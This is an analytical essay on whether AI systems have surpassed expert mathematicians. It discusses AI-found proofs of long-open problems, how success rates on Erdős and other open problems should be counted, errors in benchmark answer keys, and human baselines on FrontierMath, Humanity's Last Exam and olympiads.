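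*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recounts how hard experts had tried to solve the problem. In 1954 Nachman Aronszajn and Kennan Smith showed that the answer is yes for one important class of operators, and Victor Lomonosov extended this in 1973. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in more general spaces. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof in 2013 that the answer is yes for Hilbert space, but withdrew it after a gap came to light within days. Enflo claimed a proof of the same result in 2023, but other mathematicians never confirmed it.

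The answer is no. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that builds an operator with no such subspace. An internal model found the proof on 14 November. According to the paper's closing note, Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and helped improve the writing.

Claude started from a construction in one of OpenAI's October results, which it had read on 5 November. That result settled an easier question. OpenAI's operator has no closed subspace (again apart from the two trivial ones) that every operator commuting with it maps into itself. Two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result. OpenAI's operator does map some nontrivial subspaces into themselves, because the construction keeps its blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator. A projection flattens the whole space onto a subspace,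 and any operator that commutes with the projection maps that subspace into itself. Claude had to remove those subspaces, so it joined copies of the same block with small disturbances instead.

*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports an independent rebuild of the formal proof and notes that the mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a step-by-step explanation. Of the discoveries described here, this one is the clearest evidence that an AI system has passed the best experts on a hard problem. Specialists had worked on the problem for decades, some had believed they had the opposite answer, and people apparently contributed little to the argument itself. Starting from OpenAI's construction left less to do than starting from nothing, but that construction also came from an AI system.

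### How much did experts matter?

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* contrasts Alpöge's repeated attempts with Claude, in which his expertise played a major role, with the simple prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, when it got little more than a request to try, and succeeded in November with Alpöge. This does not necessarily mean that the hardest problems still need an expert's guidance.

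That comparison doesn't isolate what Alpöge added. By November OpenAI had published the result that starts his timeline, and he may have had a stronger model. An internal model also found an invariant subspace proof two days before Alpöge and Claude finished theirs, which suggests his contribution may not have been needed. A fair test would give the November model the same problem without Alpöge's ideas or access to the finished proof. The test would need many attempts, because one failure would prove little.

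Alpöge is also not ideally placed to judge how much he and the AI each contributed. His guidance could have been essential, merely helpful or in places a hindrance. He admits to having "little mastery" of the advanced symmetry theory used in the decisive steps, and warns that his choices may have made the argument more complicated than necessary.

There is a separate, more practical dispute over credit. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes how OpenAI's announcement on 8 September of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem set off an argument over what people and machines had each contributed. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that it had not decided whether to award the money for the AI's proof. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw,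 2026) quotes him as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

People can still improve on what models produce. They have improved the unit distance result, and Wouter van Doorn, a prolific contributor to Bloom's website who works in customer service, told Quanta Magazine that current AI systems are clearly better at mathematics than he is, but that his final proofs are simpler and more general than the ones ChatGPT gives him. This is evidence that the models of early and mid 2026 did not meet the fourth standard, at least if the task includes writing a good proof and not just finding one.

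### Are the methods original?

Some of the discoveries recombine known methods. Dunn called the quasi-Riemann proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI to show that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even without an outside force. Tao notes that their proof followed one of the routes experts had expected. It builds an approximate solution numerically, then shows that an exact one lies nearby.

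But much of human mathematics also combines known ideas in the right way. Every number theorist had access to the ideas used in the quasi-Riemann proof, and the experts who knew those ideas best thought they were not enough. So the objection is a fair one to the claim that AI systems invent new concepts, but not to the claim that they solve problems the best experts can't.

Jacob Tsimerman, one of the experts who commented on the unit distance proof, thinks persistence gives AI an edge. Scientific American quotes him as saying that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed. Persistence may well explain some of these results, but it still counts towards surpassing human experts, just as a chess program's extra calculation does. It doesn't explain everything, though. Gowers has twice spent considerable time on a problem that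 GPT-5.6 Pro then solved on its first attempt, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. He chose to report these two cases, so they don't establish how often this happens.

Another possibility is that AI systems have solved the problems that happen to suit them. The Decoder cites the mathematician Trefor Bazett, who argues that graph theory suits machines especially well while other areas are harder for them. The same article, from the summer of 2026, described the six remaining Millennium Prize problems as still out of reach for AI. By late November AI had helped settle two of them, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis.

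Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that the Riemann hypothesis answers the worry about selection, because people had named it as a test of powerful AI before a machine solved it. This is a good reply for that one problem. The invariant subspace problem comes from a different area, functional analysis, but a few famous successes can't show that AI systems are equally strong across mathematics.

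### Proofs that people don't understand

A stronger objection is that a proof nobody understands does not serve the purpose of mathematics. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular math videos, writes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that mathematicians value proofs as a sign of progress in human understanding. He argues that proofs lose their value as a sign of understanding once machines can produce them without it, and proposes giving academic credit for explanations that show why an argument works.

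Tao (2026) warned on 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes problem, that a solution produced mainly by AI could spoil it as a source of ideas. Engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well, so the problem matters less for its direct applications than for the ideas that people would develop while solving it. Gowers fears that within a decade or two the literature could grow enormously while no community of people really understands it.

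These are serious concerns about what mathematics is for, but they don't cast doubt on what the systems can do. A chess program's win counts even if nobody can explain its moves. The concerns also apply much less to some results than to others. Specialists almost immediately understood the unit distance construction well enough to use it elsewhere, and Badea took only days to explain the invariant subspace proof.

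However, a proof's originality is harder to judge when mathematicians don't understand it, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the main example. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, wrote admiringly that it "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". That could describe a vast assembly of existing work or a new idea that needed all of it. Alpöge reports that the proof has simple new ideas at its core and expects others to shorten it greatly, but he concedes that his summary of Claude's part might make no sense. Mathematicians can settle how original the proof is only by extracting those ideas and trying them on other problems, as Bloom and his colleagues did with the unit distance proof.

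## How should success on open problems be counted?

A list of solved problems shows that AI systems can prove some things that mathematicians had not, but it doesn't show how often the systems succeed. That depends on how many problems they tried, how much each attempt cost and who chose the problems. Comparing AI systems with people also requires knowing how fast mathematicians solve similar problems.

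Tao complained in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that developers announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the computing used. Outsiders can't tell how far mathematicians steered the work, or how much of a solution was already in the literature. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, summarises the lecture and adds that developers don't test different models on the same problems, so their announcements don't show when models first became able to solve them.

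On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten problems on which nobody had improved the main result for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. The newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1–5% of the problems it tried. If failures cost as much as successes, a 5% success rate would mean about $40,000 per solution, and a 1% rate about $200,000.

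### Problems that someone had already solved

Thomas Bloom's collection of Erdős problems gives each problem a status, but "open" does not always mean unsolved, which limits the collection's use as a ready-made test. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open in October 2025. Some entries were out of date, including the ten whose published solutions GPT-5 had found. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that Problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

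Google DeepMind ran the largest early test on this collection. Its research agent Aletheia, which writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, tried 700 conjectures that the site marked as open, and human experts then judged the promising answers. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the study counted 13 conjectures as addressed. Eight of these already had solutions in the literature, and the other five solutions seemed new. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports four new solutions.

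Thirteen out of 700 is 1.9%, but *From Solvers to Research* argues that this is not a success rate, because it mixes solving problems with finding old solutions. Counting only the five new solutions gives 0.7%. The 700 conjectures must also include some with existing solutions that the site had not recorded, but these affect the rate much less. Excluding 100 of them would raise it only to 0.8%.

The unit of counting can also change the total. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a formal proof-search agent that tried all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public Lean library and resolved nine. Some of the statements were parts or variants of the same problem, so the nine came from seven problems. The agent unambiguously resolved only four of these. Human help also complicates the count. *From Solvers to Research* includes a table of AI activity on Erdős problems in which collaborations with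 significant human involvement outnumber standalone AI results by about two to one.

### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was much larger, and this time the company said how many problems the model had tried. Reported totals differ because people counted different things. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 papers on 372 problems, which means many problems had more than one paper. Other accounts give 377 results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions a procedure for revising the papers, so counts may also vary by date.

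The model received about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It produced a result on 372 of them, or 9.3%. But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63% of the 372, and solutions to special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems posed.

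OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of errors, and Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs. Even if each withdrawn paper had contained the only full solution to a different problem, the rate would fall only to 5.8%. Errors that nobody has found yet could lower it more. On 10 October, about 156 of the problems (42%) had a complete Lean proof. If only those solutions were correct, and all of them were full solutions, the rate would be 3.9%. Kevin Buzzard's November figure of about 290 theorems with Lean code is higher, perhaps because he counted theorems instead of problems or because OpenAI had added code by then.

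The release partly answers some of Tao's other objections. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results needed only a single prompt to a single agent, although OpenAI published the prompts for only ten proofs. An average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, a full solution cost roughly $1,700 to $17,000. The quasi-Riemann theorem is an exception because OpenAI did not produce it by this standard procedure.

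The success rate still depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. Chance alone could move the 5.9% rate to between about 5.1% and 6.6%, but a harder or easier list could move it much further. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement came with a rate of 45%. The lists were different, so the drop doesn't mean the model got worse.

One check is the model's performance on a list that OpenAI did not draw up. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, using language models from four families to compare them in pairs. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's apparent proofs cover 90 of these 500. Even if the model tried all 500, it had a result on at least 18% of those it tried, about twice its overall rate. Its results evidently include problems that people care about. But the 90 may include special cases, and ProofAtlas ranks problems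 by importance, not difficulty.

### The same problems for every model

Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom designed *FrontierMath Erdős* to set the problems and the budget in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his site, looking for ones whose solution would earn a person a paper in a leading journal. Each model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human help or internet access.

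A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none. Astra's success rate was 2.9%, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 10%. A score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, so these scores alone don't show that Astra is better than the other models.

Adamczewski and Bloom also ran Astra repeatedly on most of the problems, often with larger budgets. The table includes the first run.

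| Erdős problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300, and the other four models failed on both. This is unlikely to be chance. The repeated attempts also show that, with this budget, Astra solved two problems reliably and the rest not at all, so 3% isn't its chance of success on each problem. The three further solutions each cost more than $300, so they came from spending more on an attempt and not just from trying again.

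The score depends on the budget limit. Astra disproved the conjecture in Problem 1 during the original run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count the result because Astra had exceeded the limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test software used another model's prices and did not stop Astra at the limit. With a limit of $405, the score would have been three out of 68.

At $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. That figure somewhat overstates the cost of solving a problem, because some of the money was spent re-solving problems that had already been solved.

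Two features of the test probably make the systems look weaker than they are. A model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, especially when the argument uses standard results that Mathlib lacks. Bloom also had to leave out some of the best-known Erdős problems, including the unit distance problem, because AI systems had already solved them. The interval from 0.4% to 10% is too narrow because it treats the 68 conjectures as independent. Seven of them are about Sidon sets (sets in which every pair of members has a different sum), and one new idea might settle several of these at once.

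### Grading problems by importance

Tao points out that anyone can produce open problems at will, for example by asking for a very distant digit of π. Solving most of these would teach mathematicians nothing, so a count of solved problems is hard to interpret unless someone has judged which ones matter, preferably before a machine solves them.

Epoch AI does this in another test, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which began with 14 problems and now has 50. The mathematicians who contribute problems grade them as moderately interesting, a solid result, a major advance or a breakthrough. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* explains that they also estimate how many people have seriously tried each problem, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. Finally, they guess how long the person best suited to the problem would have to work full time for an even chance of solving it. These guesses run from one week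 to ten years, and many contributors warned that they might be no better than noise.

By August 2026, AI systems had solved three of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones, according to Understanding AI. Some of the other 47 may be impossible. Because a program has to check each answer, the problems ask for things like a polynomial with certain symmetries, and in some cases no such object may exist. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch AI estimates 10–40% of the problems are impossible. Leaving those out would raise the success rate from 6% to between about 7% and 10%.

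Epoch AI removes problems from its test once somebody solves them, because later models could look up the answers. The test therefore can't rank models by score, but it does record the importance of the problems AI has solved. Problems whose answers a program can check may suit AI unusually well, so success on them may not carry over to the rest of mathematics.

Epoch AI also stated in advance what would make a solution less impressive, such as a person supplying the main idea, an overlooked paper that already contained most of the solution, or a company running a supercomputer search for a month. Stating these exceptions early makes it harder for critics to invent new ones after a success, or for a developer to ignore the stated ones. The grades are still a matter of opinion. Bloom, who sits on the test's editorial board, writes in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that mathematicians' tastes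 "differ widely".

### The 100 most-discussed problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, avoids relying on anyone's taste by ranking open problems according to how often research papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of results by AI systems and by mathematicians with heavy AI help. The previous record for a whole year was four, and the years from 1992 to 2025 together produced fewer than 32. The recent pace is therefore 16 times that of the best earlier year.

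djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. OpenAI's October release had a similar share, 78 of 372. The unit distance counterexample is therefore not typical.

This count has two advantages over the others. Developers can't choose the problems, and the same ranking covers the years when people worked without AI. It also has several weaknesses:

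- Mentions measure fame more than difficulty. Many papers mention the Riemann hypothesis because they prove something on the assumption that it is true. A harder problem in a small field may get a handful of mentions.
- A single breakthrough can settle several related problems, so 32 solved problems need not mean 32 separate achievements.
- A problem may attract extra mentions because somebody has just solved it. A ranking that includes papers from after the solution would then favour solved problems.
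- Nobody knows how many attempts or how much computing the 32 solutions took, so the count measures how fast mathematics is moving and not how often any system succeeds.

Confusing fame with difficulty would affect earlier years too, so it can't easily explain a sudden rise. Related problems and extra mentions could have inflated the 2026 figure in particular. Even if half of the 32 were excluded for these reasons, the remaining 16 in six months would be eight times the old record pace.

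The lists overlap, so adding djbinder's total to the others would count some problems more than once. The unit distance problem, for example, is famous in its own right and is also Erdős Problem 90. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI claims on open problems, found substantial overlap between its own table and Bloom's collection, and it warns against treating the table as a definitive count.

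### Comparing the rate with mathematicians' rate

On problems like these, the best mathematicians would probably score close to zero in the same time, so a success rate of 3% or 6% is not the failure it would be on an exam. Erdős Problem 1 dates from 1931, and nobody had settled it before Astra did.

The Erdős collection gives a rough idea of how fast humans solve open problems. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. Each month, everyone working on the problems solved fewer than six in total, or less than 1% of those open. Even this overstates the rate, because some of the changes only recorded solutions from years before. The 111 also include obscure problems of the kind Bloom excluded from his 68.

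Costs support the same conclusion. If a mathematician costs an employer $100,000 a year, $300 pays for less than one working day, and the $10,000 that Astra costs per solution pays for about five weeks. The $10,000 figure rests on only two successes. At the bottom of the interval, a 0.4% success rate, each solution would cost about $80,000, or ten months of the mathematician's time. Few specialists could expect to settle one of Bloom's 68 problems every ten months, let alone every five weeks.

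Tests on open problems are biased in favour of the machine, because they leave out the problems people have already solved. Suppose two equally good mathematicians can each solve a random half of a hundred problems. The first solves 50 and publishes the other 50 as open problems. The second then solves about 25 of those. The second therefore leads by about 25 to nothing on the published list, although the two are equally good. In the same way, a count of an AI's successes on open problems leaves out the problems that people solved and the AI would have failed to solve.

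One way to compare AI systems with experts is to test them on problems that people have solved but not yet published. The First Proof project does this with questions from mathematicians' own research. In its second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and thirty expert referees assessed the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom report that seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. No system passed on the other three, which mathematicians had already solved, so the systems had not surpassed those mathematicians on every problem.

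A direct comparison would start with a random sample from a large list of open problems, fixed before anyone tries them. Specialists would work on the problems without AI, the AI system would work on them without human help, and the organisers would record every attempt and its cost. The sample would have to be large. If Astra solved two of 68 problems and the specialists none, the difference could easily be chance. Six to none would be fairly convincing, but at a 3% success rate, six solutions would take about 200 problems on average. Five weeks of a specialist's time on each problem would add up to about 20 years of work and cost about $2 million.

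Using the historical record instead of the specialists, as djbinder does, would be cheaper. It would also avoid the bias in the two-mathematician example, because in each year people were working on problems their predecessors had failed to solve. The record can show that mathematics now advances much faster with AI than it did before, but it can't show how a given system would compare with specialists who put in the same effort, because nobody recorded how many hours people spent.

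Future comparisons may be harder to make. Tao warns that AI is using up good open problems faster than mathematicians can replace them. If systems solve the easier problems first, those left on any list will be harder on average, and the success rate could fall even as the systems improve.

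## Can tests with human baselines detect the crossing?

Most tests of AI systems use questions that somebody has already answered. Experts write the questions and an *answer key*, other experts review them, and a program compares each system's answers with the key. FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, is a well-known example. Of its 338 problems, 295 are in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 43 are in the harder Tier 4. A model can reason and run code before submitting a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem would take a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours.

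The answer key limits what a test with a human baseline can show. If the key is correct, the people who wrote the problems would together score 100%, so a system can match their accuracy but not beat it. The test can still show that a system does better than a typical expert, or than any one person who takes it. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the usual way of building benchmarks obsolete. That method used text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take experts a few hours, and it depended on experts being better than the systems.

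### Wrong answers in the key

Suppose 6% of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong. A perfect system scores 94%, because its correct answers to those questions are marked wrong. A person who believes all of the key's wrong answers and gets 95% of the other questions right scores 0.95 × 94% + 6%, or about 95%, which is higher than the perfect system's score.

Small tests add sampling error. If the answer key is wrong for 6% of a large pool of questions, a test of 50 questions from that pool will have three such errors on average, but anything from none to six would be unsurprising. A perfect system could therefore score anywhere from 88% to 100%. If the human baseline is 90%, the system's expected lead is four percentage points, or two questions out of 50. If people and the system tend to miss different questions, the test would need about 350 questions for a four-point lead to be clearly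 more than chance.

FrontierMath's original answer key had an error rate much higher than 6%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, the June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. If a perfect system would have been marked wrong on every one of those problems, it would have scored 58% on the old version. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* gives the best score before the correction as 50%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. That score may have been close to the highest the original key allowed.

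At least one of the errors is public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that several models correctly answered a sample problem as written, but the authors had misstated it. Digital Applied (2026) reports that all the models' scores rose after the corrections, while their ranking stayed roughly the same. An error that takes the same point from every model makes them all seem further from 100% without changing their order.

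On the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on Tier 4. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems, but Anthropic's result makes it unlikely that this access explains most of the rise. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the Tier 4 problems private. On those, 88% would be 36 correct answers and 98% would be 40, and a gap of four problems could easily be due to chance. Tier 4 has reached its ceiling, because no later model can score much higher than Astra.

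### Forty people take FrontierMath

In 2025 Epoch AI held a competition at MIT to obtain a human baseline. About forty people took part, roughly half exceptional undergraduates and half specialists with graduate training. They formed eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI or ask outsiders.

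The teams averaged 19%, and most scored between 13% and 26%. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the best models on the test at the time, solved five problems, or 22%, which was less than one problem above the team average. The teams combined solved eight problems, or 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. Epoch AI concluded that o4-mini had outperformed the average team but not the teams combined.

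Whether a test shows that a system has passed the best experts depends on how many fields one person or team should be expected to cover. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions in four fields, and four specialists each answer 80% of the questions in their own field and none of the others. Each specialist scores 20%, while the four together score 80%. A system that answers 40% of the questions in every field scores twice as high as any specialist, even though each specialist beats it in their own field.

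Epoch AI tried to limit this effect by choosing seven problems that a strong undergraduate could attempt and sixteen from four advanced areas that suited the participants. But no team had specialists in all four areas, so the 19% average is probably too low for a team that did. The combined 35% is too generous, because it allows eight attempts at each problem while the model had one. Epoch AI estimated that a fair figure for these problems is 20–30%.

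The full test has a different mix of difficulty. Reweighting the human results to match gave about 30% for the average team and 52% for the teams combined. But the same adjustment predicted 37% for o4-mini, which actually scored 19% on the full test, so it isn't reliable. Epoch AI set the baseline at 30–50%. Errors in the original answer key may also have lowered both the human and AI scores. If errors were as common among these 23 problems as in the rest, about ten of them were affected.

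By June 2026, when Fable 5 scored 87%, the choice between these baselines no longer mattered. But they all measure people working under time pressure. A team of four or five had about 20 person-hours for 23 problems, less than an hour for each, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The competition therefore shows that AI has passed talented teams working under a tight time limit, but not that it has passed the best experts working with their normal amount of time.

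### A scale that includes people

Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale so that systems can be compared after they have outgrown any single test. The method behind it fits an S-shaped curve to each test:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the system's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong systems from weak ones. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added people by treating each human group as another model.

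| Group | Who is in it | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | crowdworkers and other non-specialists | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | people with advanced education in another field | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | specialists of PhD level in the field | 2.54 |
| Committee of domain experts | expert groups, or experts' combined answers | 2.97 |
| Top performer | the best individual results on record | 4.53 |

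On this scale, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the domain experts, and GPT-5 scored 2.81, between the levels of one expert and a committee. According to the Lab, AI crossed the domain-expert level in May 2025.

The Lab removed eight of its 38 tests because including them ranked the average human above the domain experts. This happened because crowdworkers had mostly taken the easy tests, while experts had taken the hard ones. Several of the removed tests, such as the common-sense test HellaSwag, were built to be easy for people and hard for AI. The exclusion is reasonable, but it also removes many of the tests on which people had the clearest advantage, so the May 2025 date covers only technical and scientific questions.

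The human data are also very sparse, with only two to four scores for most groups. The "top performer" level is based on two scores of 90%. One belongs to the best player at GeoBench, a test of guessing where photographs were taken, and the other to a three-time olympiad gold medallist who took a set of school competition problems. Neither test measures research ability. On the curve, going from 90% to 95% also adds nearly four times as much ability as going from 50% to 55%, so a few errors in an answer key could greatly change the top human's estimated ability.

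Systems have since scored well above GPT-5, which Epoch AI's own version of the scale fixes at 150. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives September 2026 scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. How they compare with people depends on the skill. A late-August analysis of four separate skills placed the best systems above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, about level with skilled generalists on long tasks that require a series of actions, and still behind experts on abstract puzzles. Experts may no longer lead on puzzles. OpenAI reports 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a newer puzzle test, although noze's *GPT-6 Astra* also cites an outside measurement of 63%.

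### Specialists in their own fields

An "expert" score depends heavily on which experts took the test. On the hardest part of GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, one group of specialists scored 81% in their own fields and another group, recruited by OpenAI, scored 70%. A system that scored 75% would have beaten the second group but not the first. Highly educated people from other fields scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because GPQA's designers selected questions that most of these people had got wrong.

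Humanity's Last Exam has an even weaker human comparison. It has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) said that the low scores of early models showed a marked gap between AI and "the expert human frontier". Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* said that "humans excel" on the exam. These claims rest on specialists who could each answer the questions they had written, not on people who took the whole exam.

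Nobody could do well on the whole exam. Chemistry makes up 7% of the questions, so a chemist who answered only those, and got them all right, would score 7%. OpenAI's o1 scored 8% when the exam came out, which would beat that chemist overall without showing any skill at chemistry. A mathematician who got only the mathematics questions right would score 41%. By mid-2026 the best systems scored about 65% with tools, according to AI Stats, more than any single specialist could plausibly score. Finding out whether a system beats chemists at chemistry would require giving the chemistry questions to chemists who hadn't written them.

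The early scores were low partly by design, because contributors could submit a question only if leading models got it wrong, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. This filter makes an answer key less reliable. Suppose contributors propose 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps all 50 faulty ones, because the models' answers don't match the key. The share of wrong answers rises from 5% to 21%. The share grows further as models approach the level the test is meant to detect. If they could answer 95% of the sound questions, more than half of the remaining key would be wrong.

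Phan and colleagues did not expect their reviewers to verify every solution in full. They later had students from leading American universities work through samples of the questions, and estimated a 15.4% rate of disagreement with the answer key. If each disagreement meant an error in the key, a perfect system would score about 85%. But a person who disagrees with the key may be wrong. In a sample from biology, chemistry and health, the rate was 18% when several reviewers discussed each question and 25% when a single objection counted as disagreement.

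### Olympiads

Contests allow a cleaner comparison because people and machines get the same new problems, and the people have trained hard to do well. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems, worth seven points each, over two days. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned 35 of the 42 points, enough for a gold medal (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' work.

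In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Xiaohongshu and Huawei, announced full marks. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that companies had a deadline for their solutions and received the problems only after the contestants had finished. Xiaohongshu said it had allowed no human help. Seven of the 666 contestants also got full marks. An investor who gave the same problems to four other leading models reported that each scored 42 points.

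These systems equalled the best contestants but could not beat them, because the maximum score is 42. The contestants were also all under 20. Professional mathematicians don't take part, so the result doesn't directly compare the systems with them. Unlike in research, the organisers know that each problem has a solution that a well-prepared teenager can find in a few hours, using little beyond school mathematics. A researcher often doesn't know whether a statement is true, or whether anyone has the tools to settle it.

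Results on research problems were less uniform that year. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers of First Proof, told Harvard FAS that a few of the systems' solutions were correct and novel, while others were correct but strange or clunky. OpenAI's model had found its counterexample to the unit distance conjecture two months before the full marks at the olympiad. The olympiad takes place only once a year, so it can't date a change that happens over a few months.

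OpenAI's system beat the best human team at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the main programming contest for university teams, solving all 12 problems to the team's 11. The problems were short and the contest had a five-hour limit. The human competitors were students in teams of three sharing one computer, not experienced engineers with their usual tools.

### Using disagreement when the truth is unknown

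All these tests need somebody to know the right answers. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) compares people and a system without known answers. Several annotators label the same items, for example by judging whether a film review is positive. The method then calculates a maximum for the average annotator's accuracy and a minimum for the system's. If the system's minimum is higher than the average annotator's maximum, the system is better than the average annotator.

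The maximum depends on how often annotators agree. Two people who are both right must give the same answer, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that if one annotator is right about an item, another is at least as likely as usual to be right about it too. Two annotators with accuracy *p* are then both right at least *p*² of the time, so *p* is at most the square root of their agreement rate. If pairs of annotators agree on 81% of items, the average annotator can be right on at most 90%.

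The minimum for the system's true accuracy is how often it agrees with the annotators' combined answer, such as a majority vote. This requires a second assumption, that when the combined answer is wrong, the system is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the same mistake. The system then shares the annotators' mistakes less often than it gets right what they got wrong, so the agreement rate can't exceed its accuracy.

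Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions on pictures of coloured shapes, where they knew the right answers, and both held. They then applied the method to 10,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, five annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average annotator's accuracy was at most 87.9%, or 90.4% by a stricter calculation that also counts each annotator's agreement with themselves. The language model SemBERT exceeded both limits, agreeing with the annotators' combined answer 91.9% of the time. On a test with five grades of sentiment, no model passed.

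Xu and colleagues report 99.99% confidence in SemBERT's result, but they based this on the looser limit of 87.9%, which is only approximate. With the stricter limit, the same formula guarantees only about 70% confidence. The formula is very conservative, so the real confidence is probably higher.

The second assumption is the more doubtful one for modern systems. A model that learned from human labels may also have learned the annotators' mistakes, in which case its agreement with them overstates its accuracy. The comparison is also only with the average annotator, who is much less accurate than the best expert or a good team. Suppose five annotators are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority vote is right 94% of the time, so a system that is right 90% of the time is more accurate than any one of them but less accurate than the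 five voting together.

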